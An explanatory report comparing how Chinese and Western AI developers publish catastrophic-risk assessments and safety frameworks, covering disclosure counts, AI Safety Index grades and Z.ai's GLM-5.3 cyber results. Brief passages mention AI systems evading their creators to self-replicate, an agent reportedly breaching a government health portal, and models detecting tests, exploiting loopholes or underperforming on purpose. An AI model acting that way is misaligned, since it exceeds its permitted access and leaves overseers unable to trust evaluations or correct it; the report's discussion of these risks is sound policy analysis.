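# Publication of catastrophic-risk assessments and safety frameworks by Chinese and Western AI developers

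## What are AI developers asked to publish about catastrophic risk?

Some developers of advanced AI models publish documents about the worst harm those models could do. The documents describe how a company tests for such dangers, what it found in a given model, and what it will do if a model proves too dangerous. Governments and researchers ask in particular for a safety framework, which is a general policy, and a risk assessment for each major model. Companies first published these documents voluntarily, but the European Union, California and New York have since written parts of the practice into law.

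### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) puts the lower bound at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, about the scale of a major natural disaster. Laws define it with their own numbers, and the EU AI Act also has its own term, systemic risk, for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Both European and American laws use a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to determine which models they cover.

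Most of the concern falls on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

For biological weapons, the worry is that a model could give an untrained person who wants to grow a pathogen the laboratory guidance that would otherwise take an experienced scientist. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

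The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. Without human guidance, it also wrote working cyberattacks that exploit them, at a cost that could fall below 50 dollars a run. Defenders can use the same skill to find the vulnerabilities first, which makes the net danger hard to estimate.

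Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system that evades its creators and gathers resources to copy itself. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time were not capable of anything like this. Smaller incidents have occurred since. In September Australia said that an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The reported breach was not catastrophic, but people who test for loss of control hope to catch such behaviour before release.

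### Safety frameworks and risk assessments

A safety framework sets out the dangers a developer will test its models for, the thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model reaches one. Developers write these frameworks before the models they will apply to exist. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and the pledges that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 encouraged others to set similar red lines (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that each policy it first studied in 2024 included capability thresholds and tests of whether a model is getting close to one. Each also committed the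 company to securing the model against theft and limiting how it is deployed.

A risk assessment is the developer's judgement of the danger that one particular model poses. It is based on the safeguards in place and on dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model can help cause catastrophic harm. It usually appears in the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Some companies call this document a "model card" or "safety report" instead.

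A company can publish a safety framework or a risk assessment without the other, but each is weaker alone. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept the promises in its framework if it publishes no risk assessment. A company that publishes only a risk assessment can still decide how much danger is too much after it has seen the results.

### One model, from threshold to system card

The developer of an imaginary model called Heron has a framework that applies if a model gives a person with a basic science degree substantially more help in making a known biological weapon than a search engine would. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company must guard its weights (the model's trained parameters) more closely and put filters on biological questions before it releases anything.

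After training Heron, the company tests it on written questions about hazardous biology, such as those in the public WMDP-Bio set, and Heron does very well. An exam score is poor evidence of practical help, so the company also runs a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model adds to what people can do. One group of volunteers plans a harmless laboratory procedure with Heron's help, and another group has only the internet. The testers use a "helpful-only" version of Heron, which the company has not trained to refuse requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Suppose the first group gets 60% of the steps right and the second 35%. The company's experts disagree about whether this difference is "substantial", and conclude that they cannot rule out that Heron has reached the threshold.

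Under the framework, that conclusion is enough to trigger the safeguards. The company installs the filters, monitors for suspicious accounts and hires outside specialists to try to get past its defences. It fixes the weaknesses they find and then releases the model. The system card reports the threshold, the design of the trial, both percentages, the experts' conclusion and how well the filters withstood attacks.

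Practice falls short of this. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026, found that none of the nine companies it graded had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and that thresholds are rarely quantitative. The public therefore can't tell from a word like "substantially" in Heron's framework what result would have triggered the safeguards.

In the story, Heron also stays on its developer's computers. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor them nor take the model back. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for any other, because the developer cannot reverse the release.

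### Testing, reporting, publishing and outside checking

A developer can test a model without reporting the results to a government, report them without publishing them, and publish them without letting an outsider check them. In public debate, people tend to treat these four steps as one thing called "safety testing".

Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without disclosing the evaluations. In China, a provider must submit a security assessment to the cyberspace regulator before it offers a generative AI service to the public, a procedure known as filing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, describes a burdensome set of tests that companies must run and submit. The results go to an official, and the public learns nothing from the fact that a company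 has submitted them.

Outside evaluators can also test models without publishing useful results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, evaluated fifteen models from three Chinese companies in 2025 and rated two of the models high-risk. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports from such tests, so readers cannot connect a finding to a product. The leading American companies publish a good deal about their own tests, but the Future of Life Institute finds that almost none of them obtains a truly independent review of those tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticises "a private company grading its own homework" and then deciding for itself what to release.

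The absence of published results therefore doesn't show whether a developer ran safety tests. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Shakeel Hashim found no mention of safety tests in the system card. He wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that the company might have run them without publishing the results. DeepSeek does state in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), but this general statement provides no results to examine for V3.2 or any other release. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that counted Chinese developers' published safety results in 2026, similarly cautioned that its failure to find a result in the documents it searched does not prove that no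 test took place.

A published test also does not prove that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Heron's volunteers might have scored lower simply because Heron detected the test and underperformed. Tests can also leave out too much. The American company xAI has published a framework and test results, but a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute saw "gaping holes" in its assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. The institute also found no procedure at xAI that links a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The institute works mainly from public documents, and acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

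### Which tests count

Most of the tests that developers run under the heading of safety have little to do with catastrophic risk. Toxicity tests measure how often a model produces abusive language, and others check for bias, leaks of personal data or politically forbidden output. Sheehan says that Chinese companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on politically forbidden content and social issues. A model could pass all of these tests and still be able to guide someone through the production of a nerve agent.

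Refusal tests are easy to confuse with dangerous-capability tests because the questions can be identical. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the tester learns about its safeguards but not whether it knows the answer. The difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusal behavior while keeping the knowledge.

Counts of "safety results" often combine tests for catastrophic risk with general safety tests. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis included harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), toxicity, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities, so a single toxicity score counts for as much as a full biological assessment. Such a count is a fair measure of general openness, but it will overstate how much a company has disclosed about catastrophic risk. The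 Future of Life Institute instead grades dangerous-capability tests under "risk assessment" and places general safety benchmarks under "current harms".

### The companies

The comparison covers nine Chinese developers, five American ones and one from Europe. The Chinese companies differ greatly in financial resources. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* contrasts conglomerates such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have other sources of income, with smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Baidu belongs to the first group and StepFun to the second.

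Most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*), while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep theirs closed. In the table, "in part" means that a company releases the weights of some of its strong models but not others.

| Company | Country | Best models open-weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | In part |
| ByteDance | China | No |
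| Tencent | China | In part |
| Baidu | China | In part |
| DeepSeek | China | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Yes |
| MiniMax | China | Yes |
| StepFun | China | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | No |
| OpenAI | United States | No |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | No |
| Meta | United States | In part |
| xAI | United States | No |
| Mistral | France | In part |

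### For and against publication

The main argument for publication is that developers assess their own models and have a commercial interest in the result. If the tests are public, an outside biologist or security researcher can point out that a question set was too easy or that the testers gave up too soon.

Publication also makes it possible to compare companies' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against established risk-management practice. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the current median. Companies can adopt each other's practices only if they can read each other's policies. Public documents also help outsiders hold companies to their commitments. Because earlier pledges to pause development were public, the Future of Life Institute could show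 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped them.

However, a detailed report can itself be dangerous. A card that printed the exact prompts testers used to extract a synthesis route would show readers how to do the same, and details of unrepaired software flaws would show them how to exploit those flaws. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, since a full account of a test can reveal how a model works and where it is weak. A company that admits to a worrying result may also look worse than a competitor that says nothing, which discourages disclosure.

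Serious testing is also expensive because it takes specialists and time, and small companies have the most trouble affording it. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

These objections are better arguments for publishing less detail than for publishing nothing. A developer can state that a model reached a threshold and describe the kind of test that showed it, while sharing the prompts only with a regulator or an auditor, in confidence. Cost is a serious objection for a start-up that has not yet built a testing team. But most of the expense is in running the tests, so a company that has already run them saves very little by withholding the results.

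## How often do Chinese developers publish safety results, and how do they score against Western ones?

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found a published result for only 31 models (3.6%). For nine models (1.1% of the total), the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

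The count doesn't include Western developers. The best comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades nine companies from the United States, China and Europe on the same indicators. The three Chinese companies in its July 2026 edition score far below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about the same as France's Mistral, on assessing catastrophic risks and sharing information.

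### How SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis first compiled a list of 741 models intended for products and 116 research models. Arab 48 reports that the researchers recorded when each model became public, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and gave a number or a substantive conclusion. Jailbreak, privacy and dangerous-capability tests could qualify, but a general statement that the developer had trained or evaluated the model for safety could not. A result for the main model in a family did not count for the family's other sizes and versions.

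Thirteen models are in neither the group of 31 with a result nor the group of 813 with no disclosure, and neither Arab 48 nor The Indian Express explains why. Their developers probably wrote something about safety that was too general to count as a result. Even if all 13 counted, the rate would rise only to 5.1%. Leaving out the research models would not change the rate much either. It would be at most 4.2%, if all 31 results concerned product models.

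The timing of the results matters more. Twenty-two of the 31 appeared only after the model was available. A late result can still help a hospital or a bank decide whether to use the model, but it cannot affect the decision to release it. The delay is especially serious for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot take back.

The figure also includes releases from before any developer had a safety framework, because SemiAnalysis counted from 2021 and Anthropic published the first framework in 2023. The totals combine all the years, so they cannot show whether Chinese developers have begun to disclose more.

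### Sizes, versions and toxicity tests

Nine companies released 857 models in less than six years, an average of 95 each. No company builds 95 flagship models in that time, so most of the 857 are probably updates and smaller or specialised versions.

Alibaba's Qwen family shows how quickly the number of entries grows. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recommends four of the Qwen3 models that Alibaba released between April and October 2025. The four range from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told a conference that Qwen alone roughly matched the entire American output of open models.

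An invented example shows the effect on a percentage. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, releases it in five sizes, each with a raw version for other developers to build on and a chat version for the public. That makes ten releases. The company publishes a toxicity score for each of the five chat versions but assesses only the largest for its ability to help with biological weapons.

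| What counts as a release | What counts as a safety result | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every size and version | Any safety test, including toxicity | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Every size and version | Catastrophic-risk tests only | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| The whole family, once | Catastrophic-risk tests only | 1 of 1 (100%) |

SemiAnalysis's method gives the 50% figure. The company has done the same work in every row. Counting each version separately lowers its rate for catastrophic risk from 100% to 10%, and including toxicity tests raises the rate to 50%. If the company had skipped the biological test, SemiAnalysis's method would still give 50%, but the rate for catastrophic risk would be zero.

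There is good reason to count versions of a model separately, because developers train them differently and a small version may refuse fewer dangerous requests than a large one. The reason is weaker for dangerous knowledge, since the smallest model in a family rarely knows more than the largest. If thorough tests show that the largest cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the developer gains little by repeating them on the smallest. But if the largest can help, somebody has to test the smaller ones to find out which of them can too. Small models can still be fairly capable. On the general capability index that Understanding AI uses, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 43, compared with 57 for the one with 235 billion.

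The 3.6% figure depends heavily on how variants are counted, but disclosure is uncommon either way. If only one in ten of the 857 releases, about 86, were a new model, and all 31 results belonged to those models, the rate would be 36%. Both assumptions favour the developers, and most new Chinese models would still have no published safety result of any kind.

SemiAnalysis also calculated a percentage for each company, but warned against treating these as a safety ranking because companies name and divide their model versions differently. A company that releases one model and publishes a toxicity score for it would score 100%, while one that releases ten versions and publishes a thorough assessment of only the most powerful would score 10%, despite telling the public far more about the danger.

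SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model (one of the most capable of its time) with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control, according to The Indian Express. The number of variants cannot distort this finding, because one fully tested model would have disproved it. But the bar is high, since a developer that had published tests for cyberattack and biology but not for loss of control would still fall short.

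### The missing American figure

SemiAnalysis gives no figure for American developers. The Indian Express says only that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some of their major launches.

A count of American models by the same rules would have to include research models, small versions and everything since 2021, and the result would depend on which organisations it covered. Understanding AI lists IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, alongside Google and OpenAI, among the American organisations with their own open models. If the count included every version of all their models, the result would probably be well below 100% too. Nobody can tell from SemiAnalysis's figures alone how large the difference between the two countries is.

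For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the documents for one flagship model from each of nine companies and recorded what each company reported on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattack.

| Company | Flagship | Biological and chemical risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Results published | Results published |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Results published | Results published |
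| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Results published | Results published |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Results published | Results published |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Results published | Results published |
| DeepSeek | V4 | None | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | None | A benchmark score, but no risk assessment |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | None | None |

All five American companies had published results in both areas, but none of the three Chinese companies had published a risk assessment in either. The one borderline case was Z.ai, which published GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute did not count this as a risk assessment. The score shows that the model has some skill at finding flaws, but Z.ai did not assess how dangerous that skill was.

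Nine models is a small sample, and "results published" covers very different amounts of work. xAI, for example, reported a handful of benchmark scores and assigned no level of risk. But the comparison avoids both problems with the larger count, because each company appears once and toxicity scores are excluded. That makes it much better evidence of a gap between American and Chinese developers than the 3.6% figure. Mistral had published no more than DeepSeek, so the gap does not simply divide China from the West.

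### How the AI Safety Index works

The index covers much more than dangerous-capability tests, with 37 indicators in six domains. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute selected companies partly by their position on Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and partly by how much they continue to invest in new models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Alibaba (through its cloud division), DeepSeek and Z.ai are the only Chinese companies the index grades. It does not grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun, which all appear in SemiAnalysis's count.

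The institute's staff gather model cards, research papers, company policies and news reports, and send each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they know best. They grade against a fixed standard, so every company could receive an A, but each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get an overall score.

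Three of the domains matter most for the publication of catastrophic-risk documents:

- Risk Assessment has six indicators, which cover the tests that a company has actually run on its flagship and the part that outsiders played in them.
- Safety Frameworks has four, which cover how a company's published policy identifies, measures and treats risks and who is responsible for doing so.
- Information Sharing has ten, which range from publishing the instructions that steer a model to reporting serious incidents to governments.

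Current Harms, a fourth domain, includes scores on public safety benchmarks and a company's record of incidents. It is a weak measure of catastrophic risk, but it has a large effect on the ranking.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Information Sharing | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
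| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

The institute lists OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table but C+ in its text. OpenAI scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, so its grade is a C unless the institute rounds up.

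### What the grades show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the highest grade for Risk Assessment, which is only a C+. All three Chinese companies fail, and reviewers found that they offered little of substance to assess.

Z.ai and Alibaba nevertheless rank above xAI overall, for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. xAI has better grades than either company for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, but it fell behind mainly on Current Harms. In that category, reviewers criticised xAI over the reported use of its Grok model to make sexual images of children, while Alibaba did better than they expected on safety benchmarks. On Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks alone, all five American companies rank above all three Chinese ones.

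The American companies vary from poor to moderately good on catastrophic risk, whereas the Chinese companies and Mistral are all close to the bottom of the scale. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one" because one American, one Chinese and one European company received an overall F. Every region does have companies that do badly, but that description doesn't reflect the regional difference in catastrophic-risk scores.

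A developer can receive a D- for Safety Frameworks without having published one, as Z.ai and Alibaba did. The institute explains that reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

Small differences between companies' scores mean very little. Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01 points, and xAI would have passed with another 0.05. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers largely agreed about a company or gave it sharply different grades.

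### Earlier editions

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. Meta's grade rose, moving it from sixth to fourth. In the December edition, all three Chinese companies scored in the D range, and Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba had failed on safety frameworks. None of the three had a public framework in either December or July.

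Alibaba's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from F to D- in those seven months, even though it published no framework. Its conduct may have improved in other ways, but the reviewers could also have graded differently. The Future of Life Institute added one expert, Robert Trager, to a largely unchanged panel, and the experts are free to weigh the indicators differently than before. It also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered some overall grades without any change in how a company handles catastrophic risk. DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, but neither drop proves that the company disclosed less than it had in 2025.

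The editions also go out of date quickly. The December edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), covers evidence only up to 8 November, so it leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single well-documented release could change a company's Risk Assessment grade considerably, because that grade is based only on the company's current flagship model.

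The companies' broad ranking has changed less than their individual grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, and no Chinese company came close to them in either.

### Other transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), also assesses at least one Chinese company, DeepSeek. The index mainly measures how openly developers describe how they build and distribute their models, and its questions are detailed. For example, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the company had clarified how it acquired data for its V3 model, but had not distinguished the pages it collected itself from existing public datasets. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it used for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from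 which its own model may have learned indirectly.

That disclosure is fairly candid and would interest a copyright holder or a competitor, but it doesn't show whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. A company can score well on this kind of transparency by publishing its training methods and weights, yet give the public no information about catastrophic risk. Several Chinese developers publish both, which is one reason people disagree about how transparent they are.

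SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, takes a narrower approach and ranks companies' public safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain, but its own reviewers assign the grades. A ranking of frameworks can compare Anthropic's with Meta's in detail, but there is nothing to examine if a company has not published one.

### Are the comparisons fair to Chinese companies?

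An index based on public documents favours companies that are used to publishing them. American developers have made voluntary commitments and reported on how they keep them. Chinese developers answer mainly to regulators and send much of what they write about safety to officials.

The Future of Life Institute accepts that this makes a fair comparison difficult. In its July 2026 edition, it writes that it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep to the voluntary promises common in the United States or to the draft laws and government standards common in China. It adds that Chinese companies may have made few voluntary commitments partly because their government expects something different from them.

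The Information Sharing domain is the most open to this objection. Five of its ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation:

- reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI process;
- signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI;
- honouring the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit;
- answering the institute's own survey;
- endorsing a statement of October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

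China does not belong to the G7 or the EU, so a Chinese company has less reason to take part in their schemes. A company that ignores the survey does worse on the survey indicator and also leaves the reviewers with less evidence on others. Endorsing a ban on superintelligence is a political position and gives the public no information about the dangers of a company's models.

Google DeepMind's grade suggests that these indicators matter. According to the institute, Google DeepMind publishes neither the system prompts that steer its models nor a specification of how they should behave, so it is no more open than Z.ai or Alibaba in that respect. Yet it received a B- for Information Sharing, while they each received a D. The difference must come from the other eight indicators. Most of these concern voluntary schemes, but some cover incident reporting and public discussion of extreme risks,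 and nobody can work out how much each contributed without the reviewers' own weightings.

Some of the reviewers' judgements also rest on an assumption about who should lead on safety. The institute tells all three Chinese companies that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. An official in Beijing might answer that private companies should not set national safety policy. The reviewers' concern is reasonable, since the government may not have asked for the tests that matter, but a company that follows its regulator closely is not necessarily careless.

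The institute has tried to correct for these differences. It gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws and standards for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Asia Financial reports that in December 2025 the reviewers commended several practices that the Chinese government had made compulsory, and concluded that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. In July the Future of Life Institute went further and wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected their regulatory environment, which suggests they would probably have scored lower without that credit.

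Low scores for some Western companies also suggest that the index doesn't simply measure nationality. Mistral, a European company with access to all the same voluntary schemes as its American competitors, failed and ranks last. xAI, which is American, also failed.

The objection is weakest for Risk Assessment. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is not peculiar to American companies, and official Chinese guidance names biological weapons and loss of control among the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute asks mostly for technical information in this category. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), it urged Anthropic to explain how each of its tests relates to a particular risk, and Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails. A Chinese developer could provide the same information without adopting Western corporate governance.

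Much of the Current Harms domain consists of benchmarks that outside researchers can run on the models without relying on a company's own documents. Z.ai and Alibaba received a C- there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. This is some evidence that part of the gap in other domains reflects what companies document rather than how their models behave. But these benchmarks mostly measure refusals and honesty, so a good score cannot replace the missing dangerous-capability tests.

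The hardest problem for both SemiAnalysis and the institute is how to score companies that disclose little. The institute admits that it can be difficult to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about good ones. Its reviewers were inconsistent when they graded governance. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral and counted this against them, while others counted the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers slightly in a company's favour.

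An F for Risk Assessment therefore means that outsiders have almost no information for judging how dangerous a company's flagship model is. This seriously limits the grade's usefulness for judging how safe Chinese models are, but matters much less for judging what the public can check. DeepSeek could probably improve its grade just by publishing the tests it has reportedly already run.

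## What have Chinese developers disclosed about the dangers of particular models?

The most specific disclosures by Chinese developers concern cyberattacks. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model had become unexpectedly good at attacking software, and delayed releasing the weights. In October Moonshot reported that it had deliberately limited the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither company reported results on biological weapons or loss of control for these models.

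### Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a base model further on particular tasks. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during this stage, although it had trained the model on cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai wanted a model that discovers flaws but had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting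 them.

The card reports one benchmark for finding flaws, which defenders can then repair, and two for turning flaws into working attacks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (1,507 tasks) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, six-hour budget | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |
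| ExploitBench: average progress towards a full attack (41 tasks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 has the highest CyberGym score in the card, but all eight models that Z.ai compared scored between 77% and 85%, so the test now barely distinguishes them. The differences are much larger on the exploitation tests, where GLM-5.3 did two to three times as well as its predecessor but remained far behind the two American models.

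The ExploitBench percentage is an average score, not the share of attacks that succeeded. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% when American and British government institutes tested it, but did not achieve arbitrary code execution (running any program the attacker chooses) on any task. Z.ai does not state in its card how often GLM-5.3 achieved this. That number would be more useful than the average to a company that runs vulnerable software. Anthropic, a competitor, published a comparable result in September from its own exploitation test, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog.

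### How Z.ai ran the tests

The card's footnotes describe the test conditions fairly thoroughly. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, with reasoning effort at its maximum and no web search. For CyberGym it removed the record of each project's past changes, and in all three tests it restricted the agent to a short list of websites "to prevent the agent from cheating". The Italian technology company noze says in a piece titled *GLM-5.3* that this detail is valuable because it lets a third party repeat the tests or dispute them. Noze also points out that Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models it tested itself on ExploitGym, so the scores for American models come from elsewhere.

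The ExploitGym comparison with Kimi K3 needs some caution because the six-hour limit is ambiguous. Instead of using clock time, Z.ai adjusted the limit for the speed at which each model generates text. It used 115 tokens (word fragments) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze takes this to mean that every model could write the same amount, but the footnote can also mean that each model had six hours at its own typical speed. In that case, GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much as Kimi K3, which would explain part of its lead.

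### The staged release

Z.ai said it would release GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai would broaden access through the API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the model), and finally it would release the weights. Nathan Lambert, who quotes the plan in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, notes that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model on launch day. Subscriptions started at 18 dollars a month, so anyone willing to pay could use the model while the weights were still withheld.

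That difference still matters, because Z.ai could watch what people did with GLM-5.3 as long as the model ran only on the company's servers. It told users that it screened their requests with a classifier and monitored the model's written reasoning. According to Axios, it also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and the requirement has no end date.

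Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, eleven days after launch and three days before its own deadline.

The safety review made Z.ai's delay only about eight days longer than usual. In June, according to Willison, the company gave subscribers GLM-5.2 three days before it published the weights. Developers also have a commercial reason to sell access to a model before giving it away. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July, a gap about as long as Z.ai's latest delay. Such a delay is therefore weak evidence of safety work without some account of what the company did during it.

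### What the review disclosed

Z.ai disclosed that it was reviewing the model with security partners and would publish the weights after the review. The card that accompanies the weights contains no findings from the review. It doesn't name the partners, describe what they tried, or report whether they got past the safeguards or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result. It also doesn't specify what finding would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights.

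Z.ai does name outside testers for less sensitive subjects. According to the *GLM-5.3* card, the company Proximal ran one of the coding benchmarks and Artificial Analysis ran a test of professional work. The card's suggested citation is a technical report about GLM-5, the model from February.

Z.ai was more open about the flaws its models had found in other people's software. It set up a public ledger, which it said covered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects after experts had checked the findings and removed duplicates. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that 53 of these were public at launch, while Z.ai kept the rest confidential as it notified the projects. Axios describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high in severity, whereas My Big Plunge counts 1,097 as medium to high.

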